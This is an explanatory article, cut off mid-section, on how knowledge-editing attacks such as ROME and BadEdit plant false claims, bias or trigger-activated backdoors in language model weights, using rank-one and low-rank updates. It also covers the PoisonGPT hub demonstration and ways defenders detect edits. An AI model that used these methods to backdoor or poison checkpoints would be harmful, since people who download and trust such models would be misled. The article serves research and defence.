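# What knowledge-editing attacks leave in a model's weights

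## What is an editing attack, and what counts as its footprint?

Training a large language model sets its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine the text it produces. Knowledge editing is a family of techniques for changing what a trained model outputs on one particular matter, such as who heads a government, by calculating new values for some of these weights instead of training the model again. Researchers developed it to correct outdated or wrong facts with little computation. A knowledge-editing attack, or editing attack, uses the same kind of calculation maliciously, to make the model repeat a false or biased claim or to give it a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen word, phrase or context (the trigger). Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the widely used editing method ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) in *Locating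 and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, where they also warned that others could abuse direct editing to add misinformation or bias to a model.

An editing attack changes a model's checkpoint, the saved weights that users download, so that it differs from the base model, the original release it was derived from. The attack's footprint is the measurable pattern of these differences: where in the model they occur, how many weights changed, how large the changes are, and how simple their structure is.

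### The MLP block as a store of keys and values

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part that moves information between tokens and an MLP block (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward layer) that works on each token's vector separately. In its classic form, the MLP block multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function that sets many of the resulting numbers to zero or close to it, and multiplies the result by a second matrix, called the output matrix. These blocks hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, according to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020).

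Geva and colleagues proposed reading the block as a memory. Each hidden unit, or neuron, pairs a pattern detector in the first matrix with a vector in the output matrix, and the block returns the sum of those vectors, each weighted by how strongly its detector responds. In a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, annotators found at least one recognisable pattern for every one of 160 sampled detectors, such as text ending with a time range. But single neurons rarely determine the result. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least about 68% of examples, the layer's top prediction matched no individual neuron's top prediction.

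Meng and colleagues therefore treated the output matrix as one store instead of a row of separate cells. They called the vector that enters the matrix at a given token the key, and the vector that the matrix returns the value. (Geva and colleagues used "key" for the detectors in the first matrix; *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also applies the word to the activations.) To find out where a model looks up facts, Meng and colleagues garbled the subject of a prompt, such as "Space Needle", then restored one internal state at a time and measured how much of the correct answer's probability came back. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), restoring the MLP output at the last token of the subject brought back up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for the attention output there.

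If the matrix stores key-value pairs, an editor can change one answer by adding one new pair. The editor records the key that the subject produces, searches for a value that would lead the model to the desired answer, and calculates a change to the output matrix that links that key to that value while changing other pairs as little as possible. In ROME, this change is a rank-one matrix added to the old weights.

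When a developer fine-tunes a model on examples, an optimiser shifts the weights step by step to lower the error, whereas an editor fixes the place and form of the change in advance. Editing also uses optimisation to find the value to insert, but it optimises one vector rather than the weights. This difference in method can have large effects on behaviour. Meng and colleagues compared the two approaches on GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, using ordinary counterfactual statements rather than attacks. Fine-tuning one layer taught the new statement every time, but afterwards the model preferred the correct answer on only 10.3% of prompts about neighbouring subjects. After a ROME edit the figure was 78.9%, against 83.0% for the untouched model.

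### Measuring the difference

When the base model is available, it is natural to examine the weight difference, which is the checkpoint's weights minus the base model's, matrix by matrix. As a made-up example, suppose a matrix in the base model has the rows (4, 0, 4), (4, 4, 0) and (0, 1, 4), and the corresponding matrix in the checkpoint has the rows (4.2, 0.1, 4.2), (4.4, 4.2, 0.4) and (0.4, 1.2, 4.4). The weight difference then has the rows (0.2, 0.1, 0.2), (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4).

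The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in it. All three rows of this difference are multiples of (2, 1, 2), so its rank is one, although all nine entries have changed. For the key (2, 1, 2), the base matrix returns (16, 12, 9) and the checkpoint returns (16.9, 13.8, 10.8). For the key (1, −2, 0), which is at right angles to (2, 1, 2), both return exactly (4, −4, −2). A rank-one change can therefore alter every entry in a matrix without changing its output for many keys.

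Singular values give more detail than rank. Any matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one parts, each with its own direction, and the singular values are the strengths of those parts, listed from largest to smallest. The difference above has one non-zero singular value, 0.9. A difference with 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has those three numbers as its non-zero singular values, so its rank is three.

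The Frobenius norm measures a matrix's overall size as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The rank-one difference has a norm of 0.9 and the base matrix has a norm of 9, so the relative size of the change is 10%. This is different from the change in the matrix's own norm, which rises from 9 to about 9.67, or 7.4%. Someone who has only summary statistics of the two matrices sees the 7.4% figure.

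Finally, locality describes how concentrated a change is. Suppose a model has 20 matrices. A difference of norm 0.9 in only one of them is highly local. A difference of norm 0.2 in each of the 20 has almost the same total size (0.2 × √20 ≈ 0.89) but is not local at all. Researchers sometimes also use "locality" to mean that an edit leaves unrelated answers intact, but as part of a footprint it refers only to where the changed weights are.

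### Three meanings of "small"

The weight change from an edit is often described as small, which can mean that it affects few entries, has low rank, or has a small norm. These properties are independent, as three possible changes to the toy base matrix show.

| Weight difference | Entries changed (of 9) | Rank | Frobenius norm | Norm relative to base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rows (0.2, 0.1, 0.2), (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) | 9 | 1 | 0.9 | 10% |
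| 0.6, 0.6, 0.3 on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere | 3 | 3 | 0.9 | 10% |
| 9 in one corner, zeros elsewhere | 1 | 1 | 9 | 100% |

Measured attacks spread out in the same way. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, gave a language model tools for reading and rewriting weights and had it plant backdoors in three open models of roughly one to three billion parameters. One of its edits to SmolLM3-3B, a rank-one change to a single output matrix, altered 22.47 million of the matrix's 22.54 million entries, but the relative norm change was only 0.54%. In Llama-3.2-1B, the same editor rewired one neuron, changing 6,144 parameters, or 0.0005% of the model. Both backdoors worked on at least 99.8% of triggered test reviews.

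The dense edit covers 99.7% of one matrix but less than 1% of SmolLM3-3B's parameters, so reporting only the share of all parameters would make the edit look sparse.

The one-neuron edit changes few entries and has low rank, because a neuron occupies one row or one column of each matrix involved, and a matrix with a single non-zero row or column has rank one. Other updates can change few entries without having low rank. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning, a common last stage of training, produces updates that are "sparse but full-rank" in all layers. A narrow location does not guarantee a small norm either. Liu and colleagues' editor selected the last layer in 17 of 18 runs. The exception, a mid-layer edit to Qwen3.5-0.8B, needed a relative weight change of 7.56%, against 0.91% to 2.74% for the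 other edits to that model, and it caused the largest drop on a mathematics benchmark.

Counting changed parameters is the simplest of the measures and probably the easiest to read too much into. Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, counted every parameter that differed between a starting model and its altered version. Direct edits to Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct changed between 0.02% and 0.11% of the parameters, whereas poisoned fine-tuning of the full model changed 99.84%. Their metrics include neither rank nor norm, so a defender cannot learn from the count alone what structure to look for. The count is also a poor measure of harm. In an image classifier from the same study, a backdoor edit of 29,769 parameters cut ordinary accuracy from 91.96% to 69.47%, while one of 83,407 parameters left it at 90.53%.

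### An edited model presented as a normal release

Editing attacks matter because so many people build on weights that someone else has uploaded. In the usual scenario, described in *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), an attacker downloads a clean open model, edits it, and uploads it to a public hub or gives it directly to users, presenting it as a competitive general-purpose model. Users then run it as it is or fine-tune it on their own data. The attacker needs no access to the original training run or to users' machines, although a backdoor requires a way to get the trigger into a prompt later. A planted false claim needs no trigger, since any user who asks the relevant question will receive it. Li and colleagues call their editing "lightweight" because it uses little data, takes little time and changes a limited subset of parameters. These properties do not determine the rank or the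 norm of the change.

Studies conflict on how well such attacks still work. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, ran published attacks under uniform conditions and found that weight-editing attacks that had succeeded on earlier models were less effective on modern open ones. For newer editing attacks, however, Liu and colleagues report a mean attack success rate (the share of triggered inputs that yield the attacker's output) of 99.2% on recent models. They tested only small models on one kind of review classification. Neither result shows how well the attacks work on large models in open-ended use.

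Huynh and Hardouin's *PoisonGPT* describes how their company, Mithril Security, publicly demonstrated the supply-chain route in 2023. The company used ROME to make GPT-J-6B, a model from the research group EleutherAI, name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. It then uploaded the edited model to the model hub Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", one letter short of the real group's. Tech Newsday's *Mithril Security employs AI model to spread misinformation* covered the demonstration on 12 July 2023. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, the page warned visitors that it was not the real EleutherAI and was for research only, but it did not disclose the planted falsehood. Hugging Face disabled the repository after Mithril publicly acknowledged that the model was malicious.

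The demonstration included few measurements. Huynh and Hardouin showed sample answers, a wrong one about the moon landing and a correct one to another question, and they ran the original and edited models on a single benchmark, ToxiGen, where accuracy differed by 0.1%. ToxiGen concerns toxic language, so the near-identical score is little evidence of whether a test of factual knowledge would have caught the edit. They gave no results on other benchmarks, no download figures and no comparison of the weights. Their evidence also does not establish their claim that the edit left other facts unaffected. In Meng and colleagues' larger test of ordinary edits on the same model, answers about neighbouring subjects got about four points worse. Mithril also had a commercial interest, since it was preparing a product to certify where models come from. The demonstration shows only that an edited checkpoint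 could sit on a public hub under a misleading name and pass one routine benchmark.

### What the defender has to compare with

The original GPT-J-6B was publicly available throughout, so anyone who suspected the copy could have subtracted one set of weights from the other. This is the best position for a defender, because they have the exact base model and the checkpoint is presented as the same model, so the weights should be identical. Any difference therefore needs an explanation. The cause can be innocent, such as conversion to a different number format, but conversion would not easily explain a change in only one matrix.

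Often the base model is available, but the publisher has also fine-tuned the checkpoint and says so. Subtracting the base weights from the checkpoint then gives the sum of the fine-tuning changes and any malicious edit. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, clean fine-tuning of the full Qwen model changed 494,032,259 parameters, more than 99.99% of the total, and a later backdoor edit to the fine-tuned model changed 119,300, roughly one for every 4,100 changed by fine-tuning. They could isolate the edit because they had kept the fine-tuned model from just before it. Someone who downloads only the final checkpoint lacks that copy, and merely counting the parameters that differ from the original base would not reveal the edit.

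The hardest case for a defender is having no base model to compare against, because the publisher names none, names the wrong one, or never released it. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) states this problem formally. The edited matrix is the sum of the original matrix and an update, and the defender has that sum and the model's unedited weights, but neither the original matrix nor any information about the edited fact. Rank does not directly help here. In the toy example, the base matrix and the checkpoint both have rank three, even though their difference has rank one. The defender has to work from the singular values and directions of the sum, and hope that the update stands out among those produced by training.

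## What does planting one false or biased claim change?

A malicious update is distinguishable from trained weights only if it has a different form. For a single planted claim, the editing calculation determines the update's form. ROME, which Mithril Security used for PoisonGPT, is the simplest case because it adds one matrix, Δ, to the output matrix of one MLP block.

### How ROME calculates the update

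Meng and colleagues calculate Δ from four quantities:

- W is the output matrix before the edit.
- k is the key at the last token of the claim's subject, such as "vaccines". The preceding words affect it, so they average it over several texts that end with the subject.
- v∗ is the value that the editor has found for the desired answer.
- C is a square matrix that summarises the keys W already handles. It is the sum of each key multiplied by itself, column times row, and they estimate it from a sample of Wikipedia text.

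The update is

Δ = (v∗ − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

where C⁻¹ is the inverse of C, and ᵀ turns a column into a row. The factor v∗ − Wk is the gap between the desired value and the value that W currently returns. The factor C⁻¹k is the key after an adjustment that weakens directions common among the existing keys, so that the edit disturbs those keys less. The denominator is a single number that sets the scale. It makes Δk equal to the gap, so that W + Δ returns exactly v∗ for k.

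The update is a column multiplied by a row, so its rows are all multiples of (C⁻¹k)ᵀ and it has rank one.

The single direction comes from how Meng and colleagues set up the problem. They treat W as the best least-squares fit to the pairs it already stores, and look for a matrix Ŵ that still fits those pairs as well as possible but returns exactly v∗ for k. If the columns of K are the old keys and the columns of V are the old values, then C = KKᵀ and the original fit satisfies WC = VKᵀ. The extra condition adds one term, so ŴC = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ, where Λ is an unknown column. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives (Ŵ − W)C = Λkᵀ. The right-hand side is a column times a row, so its rank is at most one, and multiplying both sides by C⁻¹ cannot raise it. The condition Ŵk = v∗ then determines Λ and gives the formula above.

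Training does not literally solve a least-squares problem, so the assumption about W is an idealisation. But the rank does not depend on that assumption, because one new pair produces one column times one row whatever W contains.

### A two-by-two example

In a made-up example, let W and C both be the 2×2 identity matrix, which returns every vector unchanged. Let k = (0.6, 0.8) and v∗ = (1, 0). Before the edit, W returns (0.6, 0.8) for k, so the gap from v∗ is (0.4, −0.8). The denominator is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The rows of Δ are therefore 0.4 and −0.8 times k, or (0.24, 0.32) and (−0.48, −0.64). The edited matrix has the rows (1.24, 0.32) and (−0.48, 0.36), and it returns v∗ for k.

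As in the earlier toy example, keys at right angles to k keep their old outputs. The key (1, 0) overlaps with k, so the matrix now returns (1.24, −0.48) for it. The edit moves every affected output along the direction of the gap, and only the distance and sign of the shift vary.

To see what C does, suppose the matrix already handles four copies of the key (1, 0) and one of (0, 1), so that C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal. The rows of Δ become roughly (0.08, 0.44) and (−0.16, −0.88). The output for the common key now moves by 0.18 instead of 0.54, and the output for the rarer key moves by 0.98 instead of 0.72. Δ still has rank one, but its rows now point along C⁻¹k rather than k, which makes it harder to recover the subject from the weight difference.

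### The same update at full size

GPT-J has 28 layers. The output matrix in each has 4,096 rows and 16,384 columns, or about 67 million entries, so an edit to one of these matrices covers about 1.1% of the model's weights. A rank-one edit adds the product of a column of 4,096 numbers and a row of 16,384 numbers to the matrix. An entry stays the same only if one of its two factors is zero or the change is too small for the number format to record, so nearly all the entries change, as they did in the rank-one edit to SmolLM3-3B. The column and row determine the whole update, though together they have only 0.03% as many numbers as the matrix. The difference between the original and edited weights has one large singular value, whereas an unrestricted change could have up to 4,096. Rounding in the saved file may add many tiny ones.

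Planting one false claim also changes the model's answers to prompts worded differently from the edit. Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements that models initially rate as unlikely. After an edit, GPT-J preferred the false answer to the true one on 99.1% of reworded prompts. When they edited GPT-2 XL to place Pierre Curie's work in medicine, the model wrote that he collaborated with "a fellow physician" and invented the first vaccine, although the edit contained neither detail. However, an edit works in only one direction. Changing where the model places the Space Needle does not change which landmark it names for Seattle, which would take a second edit.

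### Misinformation as an attack

Those experiments used false statements to study how models store facts. In *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) treated the same techniques as a threat and proposed the name "Editing Attack". Their dataset, EditAttack, contains 868 common-sense falsehoods ("Vaccines contain microchips"), 100 long-tail falsehoods that rely on rare specialist terms ("Osteoblasts impede myelination"), and 127 biased statements about gender, race, religion, sexual orientation or disability. ChatGPT-3.5 generated the falsehoods, and people and other language models selected those that were factually misleading. Their experiments used 100 of the common-sense falsehoods and all the other items. They edited five safety-trained models with seven or eight billion parameters: Llama3-8b, two versions of Mistral-7b, Alpaca-7b and Vicuna-7b.

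Chen and colleagues compared ROME with fine-tuning and in-context editing, whose effects on the weights differ greatly from ROME's. Their version of fine-tuning trains one layer on the claim, so the change is confined to that layer, but nothing fixes its rank in advance. In-context editing puts the claim into the prompt and changes no weights. A downloaded checkpoint therefore cannot carry an in-context edit, so the attacker has to control the prompt, for example by running the model as a service.

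GPT-4 judged whether each answer matched the planted claim. The questions included a direct one and a "portability" question, which usually refers to the subject by another name, such as "immunizations" for vaccines. The table gives simple averages of the five models' scores.

| Method | Weights changed | Common-sense, direct | Common-sense, portability | Long-tail, direct | Long-tail, portability |
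|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | One matrix, rank one | 73.6% | 50.4% | 65.2% | 15.6% |
| Fine-tuning | One layer, rank not fixed | 60.2% | 48.6% | 50.6% | 31.6% |
| In-context editing | None | 92.2% | 84.8% | 88.6% | 53.4% |

The most successful method therefore doesn't change the weights at all. Results also varied widely between models. After editing with ROME, Llama3-8b gave the false answer to direct questions about common-sense claims 90% of the time, up from 1% before editing, while Alpaca-7b gave it only 45% of the time.

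Chen and colleagues conclude that common-sense misinformation is generally easier to plant than long-tail misinformation. The evidence from direct questions is mixed, since ROME did better with long-tail claims on both Alpaca-7b and Vicuna-7b. The difference is much clearer on portability questions, where ROME averages 50.4% for common-sense claims and 15.6% for long-tail ones. The formula suggests one reason, which is that a different name for the subject produces a different key, and the edit affects that key only as far as it overlaps with the original. "Vaccines" and "immunizations" may well have similar keys, whereas "osteoblasts" and "bone-forming cells" may not. However, Chen and colleagues did not compare the keys. In-context editing, which changes no weights, also lost about 31 points, so at least part of the drop probably comes from the models' weak grasp of rare terms.

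### How one biased sentence spreads

The biased statements come from BBQ, a benchmark of short scenes that mention two people and then ask, for example, which of them is bad at maths. The scenes don't contain enough information to answer, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. After a ROME edit, the five models gave the planted answer to between 88% and 96% of the 25 direct gender questions and between 81.5% and 100% of the 27 race questions. These sets are small, and some of the bias existed before the edit. Alpaca-7b had already given the stereotyped answer to 76% of the gender questions. Rewording the question sometimes removed most of the effect. Vicuna-7b dropped from 96% to 24% on gender, though it stayed at 88.9% on race.

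Chen and colleagues then asked whether one planted sentence makes a model more biased in general. For each type of bias, they planted five randomly chosen sentences, one at a time, and averaged the results on other BBQ questions. In Llama3-8b, a ROME edit about gender raised the bias score for race, religion and sexual orientation as well as gender. In one example, an edit that associated secretaries with women changed the model's answer about which of two shoppers was a thief from neutral to the Black shopper. Fine-tuning also spread bias, while in-context editing had far less effect.

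The spread may partly reflect how Chen and colleagues measured bias. Their score counts every answer that does not amount to "unknown" as biased, whichever person the model names. Every planted sentence also replaces "unknown" with a definite answer. An edit that only made the model less willing to say "unknown" would raise the score across all categories, even if it taught the model no further stereotypes. That would still be harmful, but it is a different harm from the "catastrophic" loss of fairness they describe. The results also depended heavily on which sentence they planted. After ROME edits about gender in Llama3-8b, the race score had a standard deviation of 11.6 points across the five sentences.

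A defender can't infer the size of an edit's footprint in the weights from the breadth of its effect. With ROME, even a shift across several categories of questions comes from one rank-one change to one matrix.

### What "stealth" means here

To test whether users would notice an attack, Chen and colleagues ran the edited Llama3-8b on two benchmarks of general knowledge and two of reasoning. They averaged the scores over five edits of each kind and included ordinary edits that corrected a model's mistakes. In the rows below, BoolQ and NaturalQuestions test knowledge, and NLI tests whether one sentence follows from another.

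| Benchmark | No edit | ROME, misinformation | ROME, bias | ROME, correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 62.40% | 61.12% | 61.96% | 59.92% |
| NaturalQuestions | 35.81% | 35.24% | 35.88% | 35.88% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 99.60% | 99.56% | 99.56% | 99.44% |
| NLI | 85.00% | 84.96% | 85.36% | 84.80% |

None of the three methods of attack changed an average score by more than 1.3 points. The largest drop in the table, about 2.5 points on BoolQ, came after the corrections rather than the attacks. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that ordinary users can hardly tell an edited model from an unedited one, or a harmful edit from a helpful one.

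This is a reasonable conclusion about users who look only at benchmark scores. But the experiment did not examine the weights, so "high stealthiness" here means only that behaviour on unrelated questions stayed the same. The change may still be easy to find in the checkpoint. In *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models*, Li, Song and colleagues (2024) say that detecting whether weights have been modified is "trivial" for a defender who has the originals. They add that the weights alone reveal little about the kind of edit.

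### Why a lie and a correction look alike

The ROME formula uses a key, a desired value, the old matrix and a summary of existing keys, none of which depends on whether the claim is true or why someone wanted to insert it. In the two-by-two example, suppose a maintainer discovers the edit and uses the same formula to restore the old answer. The key is still (0.6, 0.8), but the desired value is now (0.6, 0.8) and the matrix currently returns (1, 0). The gap is (−0.4, 0.8), and the update has the rows (−0.24, −0.32) and (0.48, 0.64). This is the malicious update with its signs reversed. The two updates have the same rank, singular value and norm, and change the same entries. Their signs can't be used to tell which one is malicious either, because if the original matrix had held the false answer, the first update would have been the correction.

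In a real model, the search for v∗ would not produce an exact mirror image. False claims might also need larger updates on average, for instance if the model strongly favours the true answer. Update size would then be weak statistical evidence of a false claim, since a correction can also have to replace a wrong answer that the model strongly favours. Chen and colleagues did not measure update sizes, so their data can't show whether false claims need larger ones.

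The subject matter of an edit doesn't change the form of the update either. *CounterMoral* (2026) used ROME to edit moral judgements in GPT2-XL, with a smaller experiment on Llama-2-7b. It took the key from the last token of the phrase describing an action, whereas an ordinary fact edit would use the name of a person or place. The update was still a rank-one matrix. To judge whether an edit is malicious, a defender has to find out what it makes the model say.

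### Telling edited facts from learned ones

One way to detect an edit is to ask the model about particular facts and look for signs of editing in how it answers. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Has this Fact been Edited?*, trained classifiers to do this. They edited GPT2-XL and GPT-J with ROME, MEMIT, MEND and MALMEN. MEMIT is related to ROME but can insert many facts at once, while MEND and MALMEN train a separate network to produce the weight changes. The edits came from CounterFact and from zsRE, a question-answering dataset, so the results concern standard test edits, not attacks designed to cause harm.

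For each fact, the classifier received the model's hidden state (its internal vector) in the last layer at the last token of the prompt, along with the 1,000 highest probabilities for the next token. The classifier was AdaBoost, a standard method that combines many simple decision rules, and it was trained on only 126 examples, half of them edited. The table shows its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged facts that had been edited) with recall (the share of edited facts that it flagged).

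| Editing method | GPT-J, zsRE | GPT-J, CounterFact | GPT2-XL, zsRE | GPT2-XL, CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.0 | 90.7 | 96.6 | 92.7 |
| MEMIT | 88.7 | 77.9 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| MEND | 81.4 | 59.4 | 72.5 | 53.6 |
| MALMEN | 76.0 | 62.0 | 70.4 | 67.7 |
| None (control) | 48.0 | 46.2 | 49.8 | 49.6 |

ROME edits were the easiest to recognise. Youssef and colleagues attribute this to the unusually high probability that the edited model gives its new answer. They also trained a simpler classifier on the hidden states of each layer in turn. As expected from the formula, it did no better than chance before the edited layer and improved from about that layer onwards.

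The classifier can be trained without examples from the suspect model. After training on edits to GPT-J, it recognised ROME edits in GPT-JT, an instruction-tuned relative, with F1 scores of 91.1 on zsRE and 92.5 on CounterFact. A defender who has the base model and a fine-tuned checkpoint could therefore train the classifier on their own edits to the base model. Results for ROME also held up fairly well when the training and test facts came from different datasets, with scores between 82.7 and 90.8. But for MALMEN, the score on CounterFact fell to 25.9 in GPT-J and 6.8 in GPT2-XL.

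On zsRE, the classifier's F1 score for MEMIT edits in GPT-J fell from 88.7 to 71.3 when every edited fact was paired with an unedited one that had the same answer, such as a landmark moved to Berlin and a person actually born there. The classifier had apparently relied in part on the answer itself. Youssef and colleagues also kept only edits that had worked on a reworded prompt, and they assumed that the defender knows the editing method. They left the task of detecting whether a model contains any edits at all to future work.

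The balanced test sets also make the classifier look more useful than it would be for finding a single planted claim. For ROME edits to GPT-J on CounterFact, its precision of 91.2% and recall of 90.2% imply that it wrongly flagged about 8.7% of unedited facts. At that rate, it would raise about 87 false alarms on a list of 1,000 facts with one planted claim. At its lower error rate on zsRE, it would raise about 14. A reviewer could check that many by hand, but would find the planted claim only if it was on the list.

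### Sorting edits by type

Detecting an edit does not show whether it was harmful, so Li and colleagues trained classifiers to sort edits into five types: misinformation, offensive content, misleading instructions about behaviour, bias, and ordinary fact updates. A sixth class covers unedited knowledge. They trained on 70% of their benchmark, which has 1,157 edited and 275 unedited items. Five of the eight classifiers take the hidden state in the last layer as input. The other three use BERT, a smaller language model, to process the question and answer, and some versions also use the output token probabilities.

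Across 92 experiments on four models, the average F1 score was 0.745 on a scale from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues describe the remaining error rate of about 25% as a significant risk. They edited the models with FT-M, a form of fine-tuning, and with GRACE and UnKE, but not with ROME, so their figures do not measure how well anyone could sort rank-one edits. GRACE leaves the original weights unchanged and stores new knowledge in an added module, which a defender could remove.

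The classifiers that read only text did surprisingly well. For FT-M edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of them scored 0.821, while the best classifier using hidden states scored 0.767. On Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, the text-only classifier scored 0.771 and the hidden-state classifier scored 0.842. Much of the information about an edit's type therefore seems to be in the wording of the question and answer, as one would expect if the update itself does not encode intent. The data sources may also have helped the text-only classifiers. Many harmful items came from AdvBench, a collection of harmful strings, whereas the fact updates came from zsRE, and a classifier could learn to tell the two collections apart by style. Li and colleagues reduced one such difference by selecting fact updates with longer answers.

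Both approaches start with a list of suspect facts. A model hub could prepare one for likely targets, such as vaccines or elections, but the classifiers would miss a false claim about an obscure drug or a small company left off the list. Methods that examine the weight matrices don't need a list. They either subtract the base model's weights or test the similarity of rows and the pattern of singular values.

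## What does a trigger planted by BadEdit change?

A backdoor trigger has to work wherever the attacker puts it, while a planted claim only has to appear when a user asks about its subject. The same trigger word may appear in a film review in one prompt and a news headline in the next. Li and colleagues designed BadEdit, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024, for this problem. It keeps the basic calculation of a fact edit but links many keys, rather than one, to the attacker's output. Its update therefore has a higher rank than ROME's, and it covers several layers.

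### Why one key is not enough

Before a token reaches an MLP block, attention mixes in information from the words before it, so the trigger's key changes from sentence to sentence. A rank-one edit changes the output for another key only to the extent that the key overlaps with the edited one. In the earlier two-by-two example, where C was the identity matrix, the edit moved the output for k = (0.6, 0.8) by the full gap, moved the output for (1, 0) by 60% of that distance, and did not change the output for (0.8, −0.6). If these were the keys of one trigger word in three sentences, the backdoor would work in the first, perhaps in the second, and not in the third.

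Li and colleagues say that context causes a "huge variation" in the trigger's representation, and conclude that no single key can stand for it. They did not measure the variation, but their tests with different numbers of examples give some indirect support, since planting a backdoor took about 10 poisoned examples for sentiment classification and about 15 for fact completion.

A later comparison makes the case for using many keys look weaker. *DualEdit* (2025) compares its own editing backdoor with BadEdit and ROME, using triggers that make safety-trained models comply with harmful requests. Across three sets of requests on LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B, BadEdit succeeded on 51% to 67% of triggered requests and ROME on 46% to 71%. BadEdit did better in four of the six comparisons and ROME in two, and the gap was always less than six percentage points. If the ROME baseline used a single key,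 as the standard method does, BadEdit's extra keys helped little on this task.

A poisoned example in BadEdit is a short text with the trigger inserted at a random place and the correct answer replaced by the attacker's. BadEdit takes one key from each example, averaged over several versions of the text with added wording, much as ROME does. It also uses the same texts without the trigger, paired with their correct answers, to preserve the model's ordinary behaviour on the task.

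### How BadEdit calculates the update

In each edited layer, one round of BadEdit adds the following matrix to the MLP output matrix:

Δ = RKᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹ + R′K′ᵀ(C + K′K′ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K are the trigger's keys in the poisoned examples, and the columns of R are the differences between the desired and current outputs for those keys. K′ and R′ are the corresponding matrices for the clean examples. C summarises the keys for which the weight matrix already stores values, as in ROME.

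Each of the two terms has the form of an update from MEMIT, a method related to ROME that edits many facts at once. ROME makes the matrix return the new value exactly, while the MEMIT form balances accuracy on the new pairs against accuracy on the old ones. With a single key, the MEMIT-form update has the same direction as ROME's but is multiplied by s/(1 + s), where s = kᵀC⁻¹k. In the two-by-two example s is 1, so the update is half the size of ROME's and closes half the gap between the matrix's current output and the new value.

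The clean term pushes the model towards answers it may already give. Its gaps, and so its share of the update, should be smaller where the model is already confident in those answers. Li and colleagues do not report the size of either term.

BadEdit edited three neighbouring layers, 15 to 17 in GPT2-XL and 5 to 7 in GPT-J. It divided the remaining gap to the target output by three at the lowest layer, by two at the middle one and by one at the highest. If each layer closes its assigned share and the editor then measures the gap again, all three contribute equally. A gap of 9, for example, shrinks to 6, then to 3, then to 0. A defender should therefore expect related changes in adjacent layers, although the weight changes can differ in norm even when they shift the output equally.

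Li and colleagues split 15 poisoned and 15 clean examples into five batches of six and repeated the calculation for each batch, starting from the weights left by the previous batch. For SST-2, a set of film reviews that a model labels as positive or negative, they used only 5 clean examples, because all the clean ones were labeled "Positive" and they wanted to avoid biasing the model toward that label.

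### How high the rank can be

Kᵀ has one row for each trigger key, so RKᵀ is a sum of that many rank-one matrices. As with ROME, multiplying by the inverse cannot raise the rank. The number of independent directions in the first term is therefore at most the number of trigger keys, and in the second at most the number of clean keys. A batch of six examples adds at most six directions to a layer. Five batches add at most 30, because the rank of a sum cannot exceed the sum of the ranks. This holds even though the later batches start from altered weights. For SST-2 the limit is 20.

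Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) show the same limit for MEMIT in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*. They rewrite MEMIT's update as R(I + KᵀC⁻¹K)⁻¹KᵀC⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix, and find that the update's rank generally equals the number of edited facts. Their analysis concerns ordinary edits, but it applies to each of BadEdit's two terms.

The table compares the limits with the sizes of the matrices. Except for the parameter counts that Li and colleagues report, its figures are calculated from the formula, the reported settings and the models' dimensions.

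| | GPT2-XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Size of one output matrix | 1,600 × 6,400 | 4,096 × 16,384 |
| Highest rank the matrix could have | 1,600 | 4,096 |
| Limit for the update with 30 keys | 30 (1.9%) | 30 (0.7%) |
| Limit for the update with 20 keys | 20 (1.3%) | 20 (0.5%) |
| Entries in three output matrices | 30.7 million | 201.3 million |
| Edited parameters, as reported | 31 million | 200 million |
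| Three matrices as a share of the model | about 2% | about 3% |

The reported counts match the full size of three output matrices. They confirm where the edit is, but they overstate how much information it contains. A rank-30 update to one GPT-J matrix can be written as 30 columns and 30 rows, or about 614,000 numbers. That is 0.9% of the number of entries it changes. In GPT2-XL the figure is 2.3%.

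In these models, the three output matrices that BadEdit changes hold as many weights as one complete layer, including attention, so parameter count alone doesn't distinguish BadEdit from a method that retrains a single layer. Layer-wise weight poisoning, one of the methods Li and colleagues compare with BadEdit, trained three full layers of GPT-J. That is about 600 million parameters, only three times as many as BadEdit changed. Rank distinguishes the two methods far better, because BadEdit's changes have low rank and training has no comparable limit on rank.

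The limit on the rank depends on the number of examples, and Li and colleagues found that larger models seemed to need more of them, so a defender should not look for a rank of exactly 30. The norm depends on the gaps and on how unusual the trigger's keys are, and the formula does not limit it.

### Do the keys of one trigger point the same way?

A rank-30 update could have 30 singular values of similar size, or one large singular value and 29 very small ones. The second kind would be much more conspicuous, and there is reason to expect something close to it, because half or more of the keys come from the same word.

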